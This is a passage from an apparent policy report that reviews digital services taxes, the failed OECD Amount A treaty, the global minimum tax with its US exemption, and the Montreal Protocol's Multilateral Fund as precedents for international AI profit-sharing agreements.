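By May 2024, 142 members had approved the statement describing the package, according to the OECD, but the treaty never opened for signature. Negotiators missed their final deadline at the end of June 2024. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. A month later, he told trade officials to consider reviving the Section 301 investigations.

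One US administration made a political promise that it could not get through the Senate, and the next withdrew it. The United States had never joined a treaty, so it did not violate one, but the result was much the same for a country that had delayed its own tax for almost three years.

### How Canada, India and Britain responded

Canada's tax came into force in June 2024, and the first payments, covering three years of revenue, were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw the tax. The talks resumed, but Canada gained little else from the concession. On August 1, the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off the talks again over a television advertisement.

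India ended the 2% levy in 2024 and abolished its 6% levy on online advertising from April 1, 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. By the end of August, many Indian goods faced a 50% tariff, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. The tariffs might have been even higher if India had kept the advertising levy, but abolishing it clearly did not give India lasting protection.

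Britain kept its tax and still reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, but the pressure continued. In April 2026, Trump warned of a "big tariff" on Britain (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In August, after the US administration insisted that its latest threat was "not a bluff," the British government indicated that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Talks on the tax were still stalled in late October (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

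The three countries had very different amounts at stake. Canada's tax would have raised about C$1.4 billion a year, and Canada sells roughly C$550 billion of goods a year to the United States. If each dollar of lost exports costs the Canadian economy 20 cents after workers and factories have found other customers, the dispute would cost more than the tax raised once Canada lost about C$7 billion of exports, or 1.3% of its sales to the United States. Britain's tax raises £800 million a year, and Britain sells about £60 billion of goods there, so under the same assumption it could lose almost 7% of those sales before the tax stopped being worthwhile.

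Britain's position is still risky. If a 100% tariff eliminated half of its goods exports to the United States, the cost would be £6 billion a year, more than seven times what the tax raises. On these figures, keeping the tax makes sense only if the chance of such a tariff is below about 13%, or if the government expects it could drop the tax in time to avoid the tariff. Canada's three-day retreat suggests it could.

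### The threat of a 100% tariff

In mid-June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France abolished its digital services tax. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reported that on June 26 he extended the threat to all goods from any country that "imposes such a Tax" on American companies. It was unclear whether this included countries with existing taxes. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* treated the threat as aimed at new taxes, and Trump had complained that some European countries were close to introducing them. But the later pressure on Britain shows that countries with existing taxes were also at risk.

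Trump also wrote that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals," whether or not the countries had signed them. The EU had given final approval only the day before to a deal that capped most tariffs on its exports at 15% (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The president was telling trading partners that an agreement with the United States would not restrain him if they taxed American technology companies. A government considering a long-term promise of AI payments would have reason to take this seriously.

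The threat would have been harder to carry out than the post implied. In February, the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10% global tariff under another law, but tariffs under that law can last only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Section 301 permits longer-lasting tariffs but requires an investigation first.

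The United States did use Section 301 in the following months, but over other complaints. In July, it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of countries over alleged forced labor, 冯 reported. The next day, Trump announced an investigation of the EU. His complaint was about fines on technology companies, not digital taxes, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The EU had just fined Google €890 million. In November, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity.

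None of these measures was the threatened 100% tariff. Kirkwood still described it as a threat four months after Trump's post, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that the United States has imposed it. The threat may still have had an effect. *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim that Britain dropped a planned "warehouse tax" for fear of a trade war with Trump. If the claim is true, fear of retaliation now extends to taxes that do not target digital revenue.

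### Did the taxes work?

Digital services taxes have had some success. France, Britain, Italy, Spain and Austria have collected money from them every year, while Amount A has produced none. Italy and Malaysia have expanded their taxes, and France and Poland are considering it, according to Tax Justice UK. Roughly half of the OECD's European members have introduced, announced or proposed such a tax, CBS News reported, citing the Tax Foundation, an American research group.

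The taxes also helped to secure the 2021 promise. The United States had little reason to offer Amount A to countries that were not taxing its companies, and an end to those taxes was one of the main things it received in return. But it also wanted the global minimum tax, so the taxes were not the only reason it agreed.

The countries that kept their taxes are mostly large or belong to the EU, which can retaliate as a bloc. Those that gave way include Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and Pakistan, which in July 2025 exempted foreign companies from a new 5% levy while negotiating a trade deal with Washington. Most non-frontier states are closer to Pakistan's position than to France's. Some of the revenue from the surviving taxes comes from local advertisers and shoppers, so the total overstates how much American rent has been shared.

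A reasonable conclusion is that a unilateral claim can win a promise from the home state and, for a large economy, raise money, but it cannot make the home state keep that promise. If the home state doesn't ratify the treaty, it can withhold the promised share without breaking it, and then punish countries that go back to claiming the money themselves.

It matters a great deal which side acts first. France lost nothing when the treaty failed, because it had agreed to abolish its tax only once Amount A was in force. Countries that promised not to introduce a tax had been keeping their side of the bargain from the first day. A country that turned away a data center this year in return for AI payments that Congress might approve next year would be in the same position.

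The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI, because a safety agreement could offer the United States something it values more than what the tax deal offered. In the tax deal, it would have given up taxing rights mainly to remove some foreign taxes, which it could also fight with tariffs. But it could also use tariffs to demand chip inspections, and if it believes threats will get it those inspections for nothing, it has little reason to pay for them.

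### The next attempts

Importing countries are currently making two efforts to revisit the question of who may tax digital profit. The first is at the OECD, where talks on Amount A had stalled. Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 an OECD official spoke of growing interest in resuming discussions. A month later, the G7 countries, including the United States, set the modest goal of reaching a "shared understanding" by the end of the year of the problems the digital economy creates for international taxation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026).

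Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported that the Inclusive Framework asked the OECD in October to draw up a plan for further work. That work is at a very early stage, and the 2021 treaty failed even after members had agreed on a rate, a formula and a date. An OECD plan that needs American ratification would face the same obstacle in the Senate.

The second effort is a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation. African states, led by Nigeria, began pushing for it in 2022 because they felt the OECD's talks neglected their interests. Bajpai cites an estimate that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. Only eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiations, but they included the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. The US government has said it will reject the outcome.

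Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, 2026, to work on the convention and two protocols, one of them on cross-border services, including digital ones. They plan three more sessions before sending the final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. In *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*, Fabricius (2026) says the aim is to make multinationals pay tax where they do business, and reports that fundamental differences remain.

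The drafts are still weak on the allocation of taxing rights, the issue that matters most to market countries. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions object that the article on fair allocation is not yet operational, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). They also object that the protocols rely heavily on transfer pricing and existing tax treaties, the arrangements that let companies move their profits. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) reports that in Nairobi, several African countries wanted to strengthen the duty to act against harmful tax practices, but Mexico, Switzerland, Spain and others opposed the change.

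Unlike Amount A, a tax on cross-border services could work without American cooperation. If a Kenyan bank paid $1 million for AI services, Kenyan law could require it to send, say, 5% ($50,000) to the tax office and the remaining $950,000 to the supplier.

Older treaties could still prevent this in many countries. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reported that some governments in August supported a duty to renegotiate tax treaties to match the convention. That duty would bind only states that joined. If the United States stayed out, its treaty with France would still limit what France could tax, but countries without a US tax treaty, including Kenya and Nigeria, would be freer to act.

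They would still be exposed to tariffs. A shared UN rule might help, because punishing a hundred countries at once would raise prices for American consumers far more than punishing Canada did. But the United States has recently imposed tariffs on most of the world for other reasons, so those countries could not count on higher prices to deter it.

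## The global minimum tax and the exemption for American companies

The global minimum tax, the other half of the 2021 deal, survived. Each country could introduce it through its own law, while Amount A needed a treaty that the United States had to ratify. By May 2026, 50 jurisdictions (a term that includes places such as Jersey, which are not independent states) had a recognized top-up tax on profit booked within their borders, according to the OECD's *Global minimum tax release of a common understanding of implementing jurisdictions* (2026). The United States never adopted the rules, and in January 2026 it won an exemption for its companies from two of the three ways countries can collect the tax.

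### Who collects the top-up tax

The minimum tax applies to multinational groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. Each group works out its tax rate separately for every country where it operates. If the rate in a country is below 15%, it owes

top-up tax = (15% − rate paid) × profit in that country.

Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $5 million there, so a top-up tax of $10 million is due. The law firm Mayer Brown describes three rules for collecting it, which apply in this order:

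1. The country where the subsidiary books the profit may collect the $10 million through a domestic top-up tax. Nothing is then left for anyone else.
2. If that country doesn't collect, the parent company's country may do so under the income inclusion rule. If the parent's country has no such rule, a country that is home to a holding company in the middle of the group may collect for the subsidiaries below it.
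3. If some of the tax is still unpaid, other countries where the group operates may divide it among themselves under the undertaxed profits rule.

The undertaxed profits rule gives equal weight to employees and to tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. Suppose only France and Japan apply it to this group, and France has 60% of the group's employees in the two countries and 40% of its tangible assets there. France's share is the average of 60% and 40%, which is 50%, or $5 million.

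The example ignores an allowance that exempts some profit in proportion to the wages a group pays and the tangible assets it owns in a country. The percentage is gradually falling to 5%. At that level, a subsidiary that owned only the rights to an AI model would have almost nothing to deduct and would owe nearly the full $10 million. A subsidiary with a data center containing $1 billion of buildings and machines could deduct $50 million of its $100 million profit and would owe $5 million. The allowance roughly exempts the normal return on physical investment, so the top-up tax falls mainly on excess profit that companies can easily move between countries.

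### What a low-tax country gains by joining

A low tax rate attracts companies only if no other government collects the difference. The table shows the example country's choices.

| Situation | Company pays | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% tax, before the minimum tax | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 5% tax, while others enforce the minimum | $15 million | $5 million | $10 million |
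| 5% tax plus a domestic top-up tax | $15 million | $15 million | $0 |

Once other countries are ready to collect, the low rate no longer saves the company money. A country that stays out gives $10 million a year to foreign treasuries. In Barrett's models of environmental treaties, a holdout benefits from what the members spend, but here the members collect the tax that the holdout doesn't. That gives them a reason to enforce the rules even if they care little about the principle.

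But the low-tax country has to believe that others will enforce the minimum tax. If it adds a top-up tax and nobody else does, the company may move its profit to another island, and the country will lose even the original $5 million. Let p be the chance that others will enforce the minimum, and suppose that the company would certainly leave if they did not. Adding the tax then brings in $15 million × p on average, while leaving things as they are brings in a certain $5 million. The country should add the tax only if p is greater than one-third.

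A large economy therefore had to go first, and the EU did. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) notes that EU members agreed unanimously in late 2022 to introduce the minimum tax, and that many more countries did so in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, the OECD's register listed 30 domestic top-up taxes and 29 income inclusion rules, according to RegFollower. By May 2026, it listed 50 and 44, respectively. The latest domestic taxes to qualify were those of the Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman.

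These numbers overstate how quickly countries were joining, because the register records when a law completes the OECD's process rather than when a parliament passes it. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* also notes that no jurisdiction is required to introduce the rules. Countries seek recognition because it determines which country collects the tax first.

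The United Arab Emirates has had a domestic top-up tax since January 2025 (Nagraj, 2025). Its ordinary corporate rate is 9%, so a large multinational that earns $100 million there owes another $6 million. The Emirati government now collects this money, which might otherwise have gone to Germany or Japan. Even some of the best-known tax havens expect to gain, despite earlier concern that higher taxes would drive multinationals away. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda anticipate substantial windfalls, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026).

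### Ireland's receipts

Ireland attracted multinationals for decades with a 12.5% tax on trading profits. The top-up on $100 million of profit taxed at that rate is only $2.5 million, but companies book very large profits in Ireland. Corporation tax raised €32.9 billion in 2025, excluding money from a court ruling against Apple, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. The Fiscal Council, Ireland's budget watchdog, estimated in its *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) that Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple probably paid almost half of the 2025 total. Microsoft alone paid around €5.6 billion in the year to June 2026.

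The Irish finance department once expected international tax reform to cost the country €2 billion in 2026. By October 2025 it expected a gain of €3 billion, according to the Fiscal Council's *Flash Release Budget 2026* (2025). Companies had been liable for the 15% rate since 2024, but their first payments were not due until 2026, as The Irish Times' *Underlying State budget deficit expected to jump to almost €14bn next year* (2025) explained.

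The finance department attributed about €1.1 billion of the corporation tax it received in July 2026 to the new rate, according to Hiru News (2026). Total corporation tax that month was €1.3 billion, only 5% more than a year earlier. Ordinary payments must therefore have been much lower than usual, so one month is a poor guide to how much the top-up adds. In November, the government collected a record €10.8 billion in corporation tax. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked the record to both the new rate and better-than-expected earnings in the technology sector.

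The Irish government now expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The 2027 figure is about 15% of the corporation tax Ireland collected in 2025, or roughly €900 per resident, and is well above the UN's $3 billion target for its proposed AI fund.

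Very little of this money goes to the countries where the customers are. In September, after comments by France's finance minister, Irish finance minister Simon Harris said that Ireland would not share its tax revenue from technology companies with other EU states (*Tax take from Irish-based tech companies will not be shared*, The Irish Times, 2026). Kenya is in a weaker position than France. Its ordinary corporate rate is 30%, so its new top-up tax will mostly affect companies with special tax breaks. The tax will raise nothing from an AI company that sells to Kenyan banks but books the profit in Dublin.

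### Other reasons for adopting the tax

An EU directive obliged Ireland to adopt the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The directive left the domestic top-up tax optional, but Ireland chose to have one. The order of collection gave it a strong reason to collect the money itself.

The EU directive needed unanimous approval, and Hungary blocked it for months before dropping its veto in December 2022 as part of a wider settlement. The other members approved Hungary's plan for spending EU recovery money and froze less of its other funding than the European Commission had proposed. In this case, money helped secure a reluctant state's consent, though the minimum tax was only one of several issues in the settlement.

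The directive does not bind countries outside the EU, but they had other reasons to cooperate. The EU had been blacklisting tax havens since 2017, and small financial centers depend on good relations with European banks and regulators. Gulf governments also wanted income that didn't come from oil.

The design of the new taxes is better evidence that the collection rules mattered. Bermuda and the Bahamas introduced a 15% tax only for groups above the €750 million threshold, which would otherwise have owed the money to another country. Both still charge smaller companies no corporate income tax. A government that mainly wanted to look respectable, or to raise money from business in general, would have had little reason to limit the tax to those groups.

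### How the United States left

President Biden's administration supported the minimum tax in 2021, but Congress never adopted the rules. That November, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have brought American law close to them, but it failed in the Senate. In 2022, Congress instead passed a 15% minimum tax on the profits that very large corporations report to shareholders.

The United States has taxed its companies' foreign profits at a minimum rate since 2017, but it lets them average the tax they pay across countries. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. Its average rate is 10%, so a 15% minimum on the total would add $10. The global minimum tax treats each country separately and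 would add $15. The American rate is also lower, at 12.6% to 14%.

Because the United States did not apply the global rules, other countries could collect from its companies. An American group's Dutch holding company could owe the top-up tax on the group's subsidiary in a tax haven. Under the undertaxed profits rule, foreign governments could eventually have taxed even profit earned in the United States if research credits cut a company's rate there below 15%. Trump objected that the rules allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income," according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

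Critics also objected to the minimum tax on budgetary grounds. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2023 that the United States would lose about $122 billion in tax revenue over roughly a decade if other countries adopted the tax and it did not. This is partly because American companies can subtract much of their foreign tax from what they owe at home.

In May 2025, the House passed a retaliatory tax, Section 899, as part of a budget bill. It would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from any country with taxes that the United States considered unfair, including the undertaxed profits rule and digital services taxes. The rate would have risen by five percentage points a year. Suppose a European company received $100 million a year in dividends from its American subsidiary, and a treaty limited the tax to 5%. Its tax would have risen from $5 million to $10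 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and more after that.

Section 899 would have been costly for the United States as well, since foreign investors might have sold American assets or built their next factory elsewhere. Before Congress decided whether to accept that cost, the other G7 governments reached an understanding with the US Treasury in late June 2025 that American groups would be exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Lawmakers then removed Section 899 from the bill, as RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* notes. The OECD welcomed the G7's statement as a breakthrough.

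The understanding covered seven governments, and the rest of the Inclusive Framework still had to agree. On January 5, 2026, the framework's 147 members accepted a "side-by-side" package that put the exemption into effect. The OECD said the package would protect the ability of all jurisdictions, particularly developing countries, to be the first to tax income generated within their borders.

Most members had little reason to refuse. A country like Kenya is home to few multinational parent companies and would have collected little from American groups' profits in tax havens. The package let it keep its own top-up tax, and a collapse of the talks could have brought Section 899 back. Mayer Brown said that adopting the exemption promptly would also make new retaliatory taxes on companies based outside the United States less likely. By September 2026, Trump had dropped his threat to retaliate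 over the minimum tax, according to the International Bar Association, but he was still making threats over digital services taxes.

### What still applies to American companies

The exemption removes the two ways foreign governments could tax profit booked in other countries, but a country can still tax profit booked within its own borders.

| Rule | Who collects | American groups in 2024 and 2025 | American groups from 2026 |
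|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the profit is booked | Applies | Applies |
| Income inclusion rule | The country of the parent or a holding company | Applies | Exempt |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates | Applies to foreign profit from 2025 | Exempt |

The exemption depends on where the group's ultimate parent company is. A French group that owns subsidiaries through an American holding company is still subject to the full rules. An American group has to claim the exemption, and it might remain liable temporarily in a country whose constitution or parliament delays the change.

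Any home state can qualify in principle, but only the United States has done so far. Mayer Brown lists the main tests: a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax on much of large companies' domestic profit, a broad tax on their foreign profit, and no material risk that either kind of profit will bear less than 15% overall. Milin and Georges argue that the drafters designed the criteria to match existing American law, and doubt that the United States meets the last test after its tax cuts of 2017 and 2025.

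Other countries can ask to qualify for the exemption in 2027 and 2028. The United States could lose it if Congress cut the corporate rate far enough or repealed the country's own minimum tax. In March, officials were still working out what would happen to corporate groups that move in and out of the exemption, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Working on Continuity Guidance for ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal* (2026).

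### Do hosts still have a reason to collect?

Suppose the subsidiary that earns $100 million at a 5% tax rate belongs to an American company. If the host country does not collect the $10 million top-up, no other country can now use the minimum tax to collect it. The United States may collect some tax under its own rules. In simplified form, it charges 12.6% of a company's total foreign profit and subtracts 90% of the foreign tax paid.

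If the subsidiary earns the company's only foreign profit, the United States charges $12.6 million and subtracts $4.5 million, which leaves $8.1 million. If the host adds its top-up tax, the amount to subtract rises to $13.5 million and the United States collects nothing. If the company also earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25%, the United States charges $25.2 million on the combined profit, but the company can subtract $27 million even without the host's top-up tax, so the United States collects nothing either way. The table shows the tax on the low-taxed subsidiary's profit in each case.

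| Company's other foreign profit | Host adds a top-up tax? | Host collects | United States collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $5 million | $8.1 million | $13.1 million |
| None | Yes | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| $100 million taxed at 25% | No | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| $100 million taxed at 25% | Yes | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |

If the company has no other foreign profit, the host gains $10 million while the company pays only $1.9 million more. The US Treasury loses the other $8.1 million, and the company has little reason to leave. If the company has highly taxed profit elsewhere, it pays the whole $10 million and would save that amount each year by moving to a country that did not collect the tax. Before the exemption, such a move would have saved nothing as long as other countries enforced the rules. Hosts therefore have less reason to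 collect from some American companies, especially those with large operations in high-tax countries.

A host cannot easily make an exception for American companies. KPMG (2026) warned that excluding exempt groups from a domestic top-up tax would put the tax's recognized status at risk. Other countries might then refuse to take the tax fully into account, and the host's European and Japanese companies could pay twice. If the host abolished the tax, other countries would collect from all its non-American companies.

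The host country could also keep the tax and return the money in another form. Speck asks whether the minimum tax will start a new round of competition for multinationals, including through tax incentives. Suppose the host collects the full $15 million and gives the company a $10 million research credit, payable in cash. The rules count this kind of credit as income, not as a tax cut, so the company's profit rises to $110 million and its minimum tax to $16.5 million. After the credit, the company pays a net $6.5 million, not much more than the original $5 million.

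The January package left more room for such incentives if they depend on real activity, up to a limit based on wages and tangible assets. Milin and Georges expect this to help mostly developed countries, which have higher payroll costs and more factories. A poor country that used to attract investors with a tax holiday would be less able to match those countries' incentives.

Host countries are still collecting their top-up taxes so far. The four newest domestic top-up taxes completed the OECD's process after the exemption took effect. *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax* (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026) describes new rules on registration, filing and enforcement, which a government about to abandon the tax would have little reason to issue. In Ireland, the tax adviser Peter Vale told The Irish Times that the American exemption made the 15% rate look secure (*Ireland's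 tax hedge set to continue*, 2026). With the dispute settled, Ireland could expect to keep taxing the American companies that book profit there.

This evidence is early. Many of the laws predate the exemption, and the first payments relate to years when American groups were not exempt. Companies generally have 15 months after the end of a year to file returns, so most returns for 2026, the first year of the exemption, will arrive in 2028.

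### Did the exemption save the minimum tax?

OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called the January agreement a "landmark decision in international tax co-operation." The case for his view depends on what would have happened without it. Congress was not about to adopt the rules, and the other G7 governments had already shown that they would not risk Section 899. Milin and Georges criticize the package but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax or facing American retaliation. On this view, the members gave up a claim they were unlikely to collect and kept the domestic taxes that were already raising money.

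Clausing argues that the exemption weakened the agreement and gave countries more reason to compete on tax and companies more opportunity to avoid it. American groups make up nearly a quarter of those covered, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026), and they include NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google. Other states may seek the same treatment, and Mayer Brown says some foreign groups may move their headquarters to the United States to get the exemption. If enough groups escaped the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, low-tax countries would no longer need to fear that other countries would collect the tax they chose not to charge.

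The revenue at stake is uncertain. In 2024, OECD economists estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, but that was before the exemption. A rough formula for the part now at risk is

revenue at risk = total revenue × American groups' share × share of their low-taxed profit in countries that do not collect.

Assuming a total of $170 billion, of which American groups account for 40%, $34 billion a year is at risk if half of their low-taxed profit is in countries without a top-up tax. That is a fifth of the total. If only a tenth of the profit is in such countries, the figure falls to $6.8 billion. The shares are assumptions, and the United States would collect some of the money itself, but the calculation shows why the two verdicts differ so much. The exemption costs little while nearly all the important host countries collect the top-up tax, but it could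 cost a great deal if a few of them stopped.

Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the minimum tax has survived in a weaker form. The members plan to review the arrangement by 2029 and look for signs that companies are shifting more profit to tax havens. Congress could also change US policy before then. Clausing proposes that Congress tax American companies' foreign profits at about 23% to 25%, adopt the undertaxed profits rule and then negotiate improvements with other governments. That would turn the United States from the main exception into one of the strictest enforcers, but it would require a Congress very different from the one that passed the 2025 budget bill.

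### Small holdouts and the largest home state

The minimum tax put pressure on small low-tax states without any transfer to them. Bermuda's government could collect the tax or leave other governments to collect it. It could not punish them for doing so, and foreign-owned companies, not local voters, would pay most of the tax. The government also needed little trust in the other members, since it would receive the money as soon as its own law took effect. Countries that held back their digital services taxes while waiting for Amount A had no such protection if other members failed to act.

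The same penalty failed against the United States. American companies would have paid much of the tax, and the US Treasury would have lost revenue. The United States could also retaliate against any government that tried to collect. Suppose a European country expected to collect €1 billion a year from American groups under the undertaxed profits rule, and its own companies and investors received €20 billion a year in income subject to Section 899. A five-point increase in the US tax rate on that income would cost them €1 billion in the first year, and a ten-point increase would cost them €2 billion in the second. In the second year, they would lose more than their government collected, even though the rule was meant to reward countries that enforced it.

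The other members gave the United States, the largest home state, a concession worth money so that it would leave the rest of the system alone. AI profit sharing would need money to move in the opposite direction, from the United States to countries with much less power to retaliate. An AI agreement might bring in small holdouts at little cost if it had a penalty that paid the countries enforcing it, but most of the companies that earn AI rents are based in the United States, where such a penalty has already failed.

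## Treaties that paid states to join

Unlike the tax deals, several earlier agreements offered money or technology to states that accepted limits on their conduct. The most successful was the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, though it relied partly on a threat.

### A treaty that most poor countries ignored

The best-known of these chemicals are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten more years.

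The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them by 1993. Members also agreed to stop buying from those countries refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. A country with no CFC factories would therefore lose its supply if it refused to join.

Even so, very few developing countries other than Mexico joined before 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). China and India could make CFCs themselves, so the ban was little threat to them. DeSombre explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) that they might also have supplied other countries outside the treaty and created a separate trading bloc. At the time, forecasters expected the two countries to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption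 by 2008.

### Paying the extra cost

China and India made clear that they would join the Montreal Protocol only if they got enough money. In June 1990, the members agreed in London to create what became the Multilateral Fund. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and almost all other developing countries followed.

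The Fund pays "the agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra costs that donors and recipients agree the treaty causes. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new machinery to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $1 million on replacement machinery anyway, the incremental cost is $2 million. The Fund can pay that amount, but it doesn't pay the government for signing or give it a share of the profit that chemical companies make on the substitutes.

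Rich countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget. A committee of seven members from rich countries and seven from developing ones approves the projects. Without a consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. Recipients therefore have a share of the power as well as the money, and many governments now want both in AI.

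The Multilateral Fund's sums are modest. Its listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, or $173 million a year, though this counts some money twice because unspent funds carry over. According to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, it has made $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, an average of about $31 million per country over 35 years, or less than $1 million a year. The Fund's average annual budget would be enough for only two countries like the hypothetical one that needed $75 million a year to join an AI agreement.

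The Fund could pay so little because each project had a fairly clear price. By 1997, the World Bank was using $250 million of the Fund's money to eliminate more than 50,000 tons of annual use, or about $5,000 a ton. The UN Development Programme's projects cost about $7,800 a ton. Much of the money went to companies in rich countries that sold the new equipment and chemicals, so they had a reason to support the Fund. A cash transfer from AI profits would have no such supporters unless recipients spent it on the payer's exports.

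### How much did the fund do, and how much the ban?

South Korea is the best evidence for the ban. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Switching was also estimated to cost much more than the country expected to get from the Fund. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs even if they no longer contained any. South Korea joined in 1992, apparently partly because of this threat. The next year, the members decided not to pursue that ban because detecting traces of the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth.

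China is better evidence for the Fund, since it stayed out while only the ban was in place and joined soon after the money was offered. India's case is more mixed. It joined both because its potential export market was shrinking and because members had promised to help pay for the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the two effects, but it suggests that the Fund first brought in China and India, and that the ban then gave practically every other country a reason to join, because each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners. Suppose complying costs a country $10 million a year, and losing all its trade in the restricted goods would cost it $20 million. If members account for 30% of that trade, staying out costs the country $6 million, so it would need at least $4 million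 in aid to join. If they account for 60%, staying out costs $12 million, and the country will join without payment.

A growing ban lowers the price of recruiting later members, which is encouraging for a payer worried that each new signature will raise it. This works only if the payer first recruits the states that could supply the others. In AI, those are the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines.

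Like the Montreal Protocol, other environmental treaties that offer assistance tend to have wide membership. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. Those that promised assistance to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar ones that did not. Specific targets reduced ratifications by 30%, while monitoring and enforcement provisions had no clear effect.

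The figure for assistance is too large to take as the effect of money alone. Negotiators who want nearly every country to join are more likely to include assistance, and they probably campaign harder for signatures. The study also treats a small training program and a multibillion-dollar fund as the same thing. Most importantly, it counts ratifications and doesn't measure whether governments kept their promises.

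### What the Fund's recipients did

Recipients sometimes exploited the Fund. In 1996, China asked for money to convert a plant that made halons, ozone-destroying chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other plants to make more of them. The rules allowed this at the time. The Fund's committee later required countries to show that their total consumption was falling, and it refused to pay to convert or close plants built after August 1995. Anyone who wanted a similar cutoff when paying states to join an AI agreement would have to set the date before governments knew that money was coming.

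The ten-year delay for developing countries also let the largest producers raise their output and so gain bargaining power. In 1999, Malaysia indicated that it would postpone its phase-out of CFCs until more money was available. *Who will win the ozone game?* identifies the ten-year delay as a cause of instability in the agreement. A similar delay for AI would let countries build data centers before the limits applied, then demand more money to shut those data centers down.

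There was also cheating. In the 1990s, smugglers brought so many CFCs into the United States that in some ports only the illegal drug trade was worth more. Atmospheric measurements later showed that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay $150 million to close CFC factories. The episode exposed a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions, according to the EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

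Emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings, but the members are still arguing about a gap between reported and measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on steps against illegal trade.

Despite these failures, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2016, the members extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Almost all members have met their initial HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund's plans for the first stage of cutting HFCs cover 91 countries and cost $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each. In Kigali, the members also agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money.

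### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

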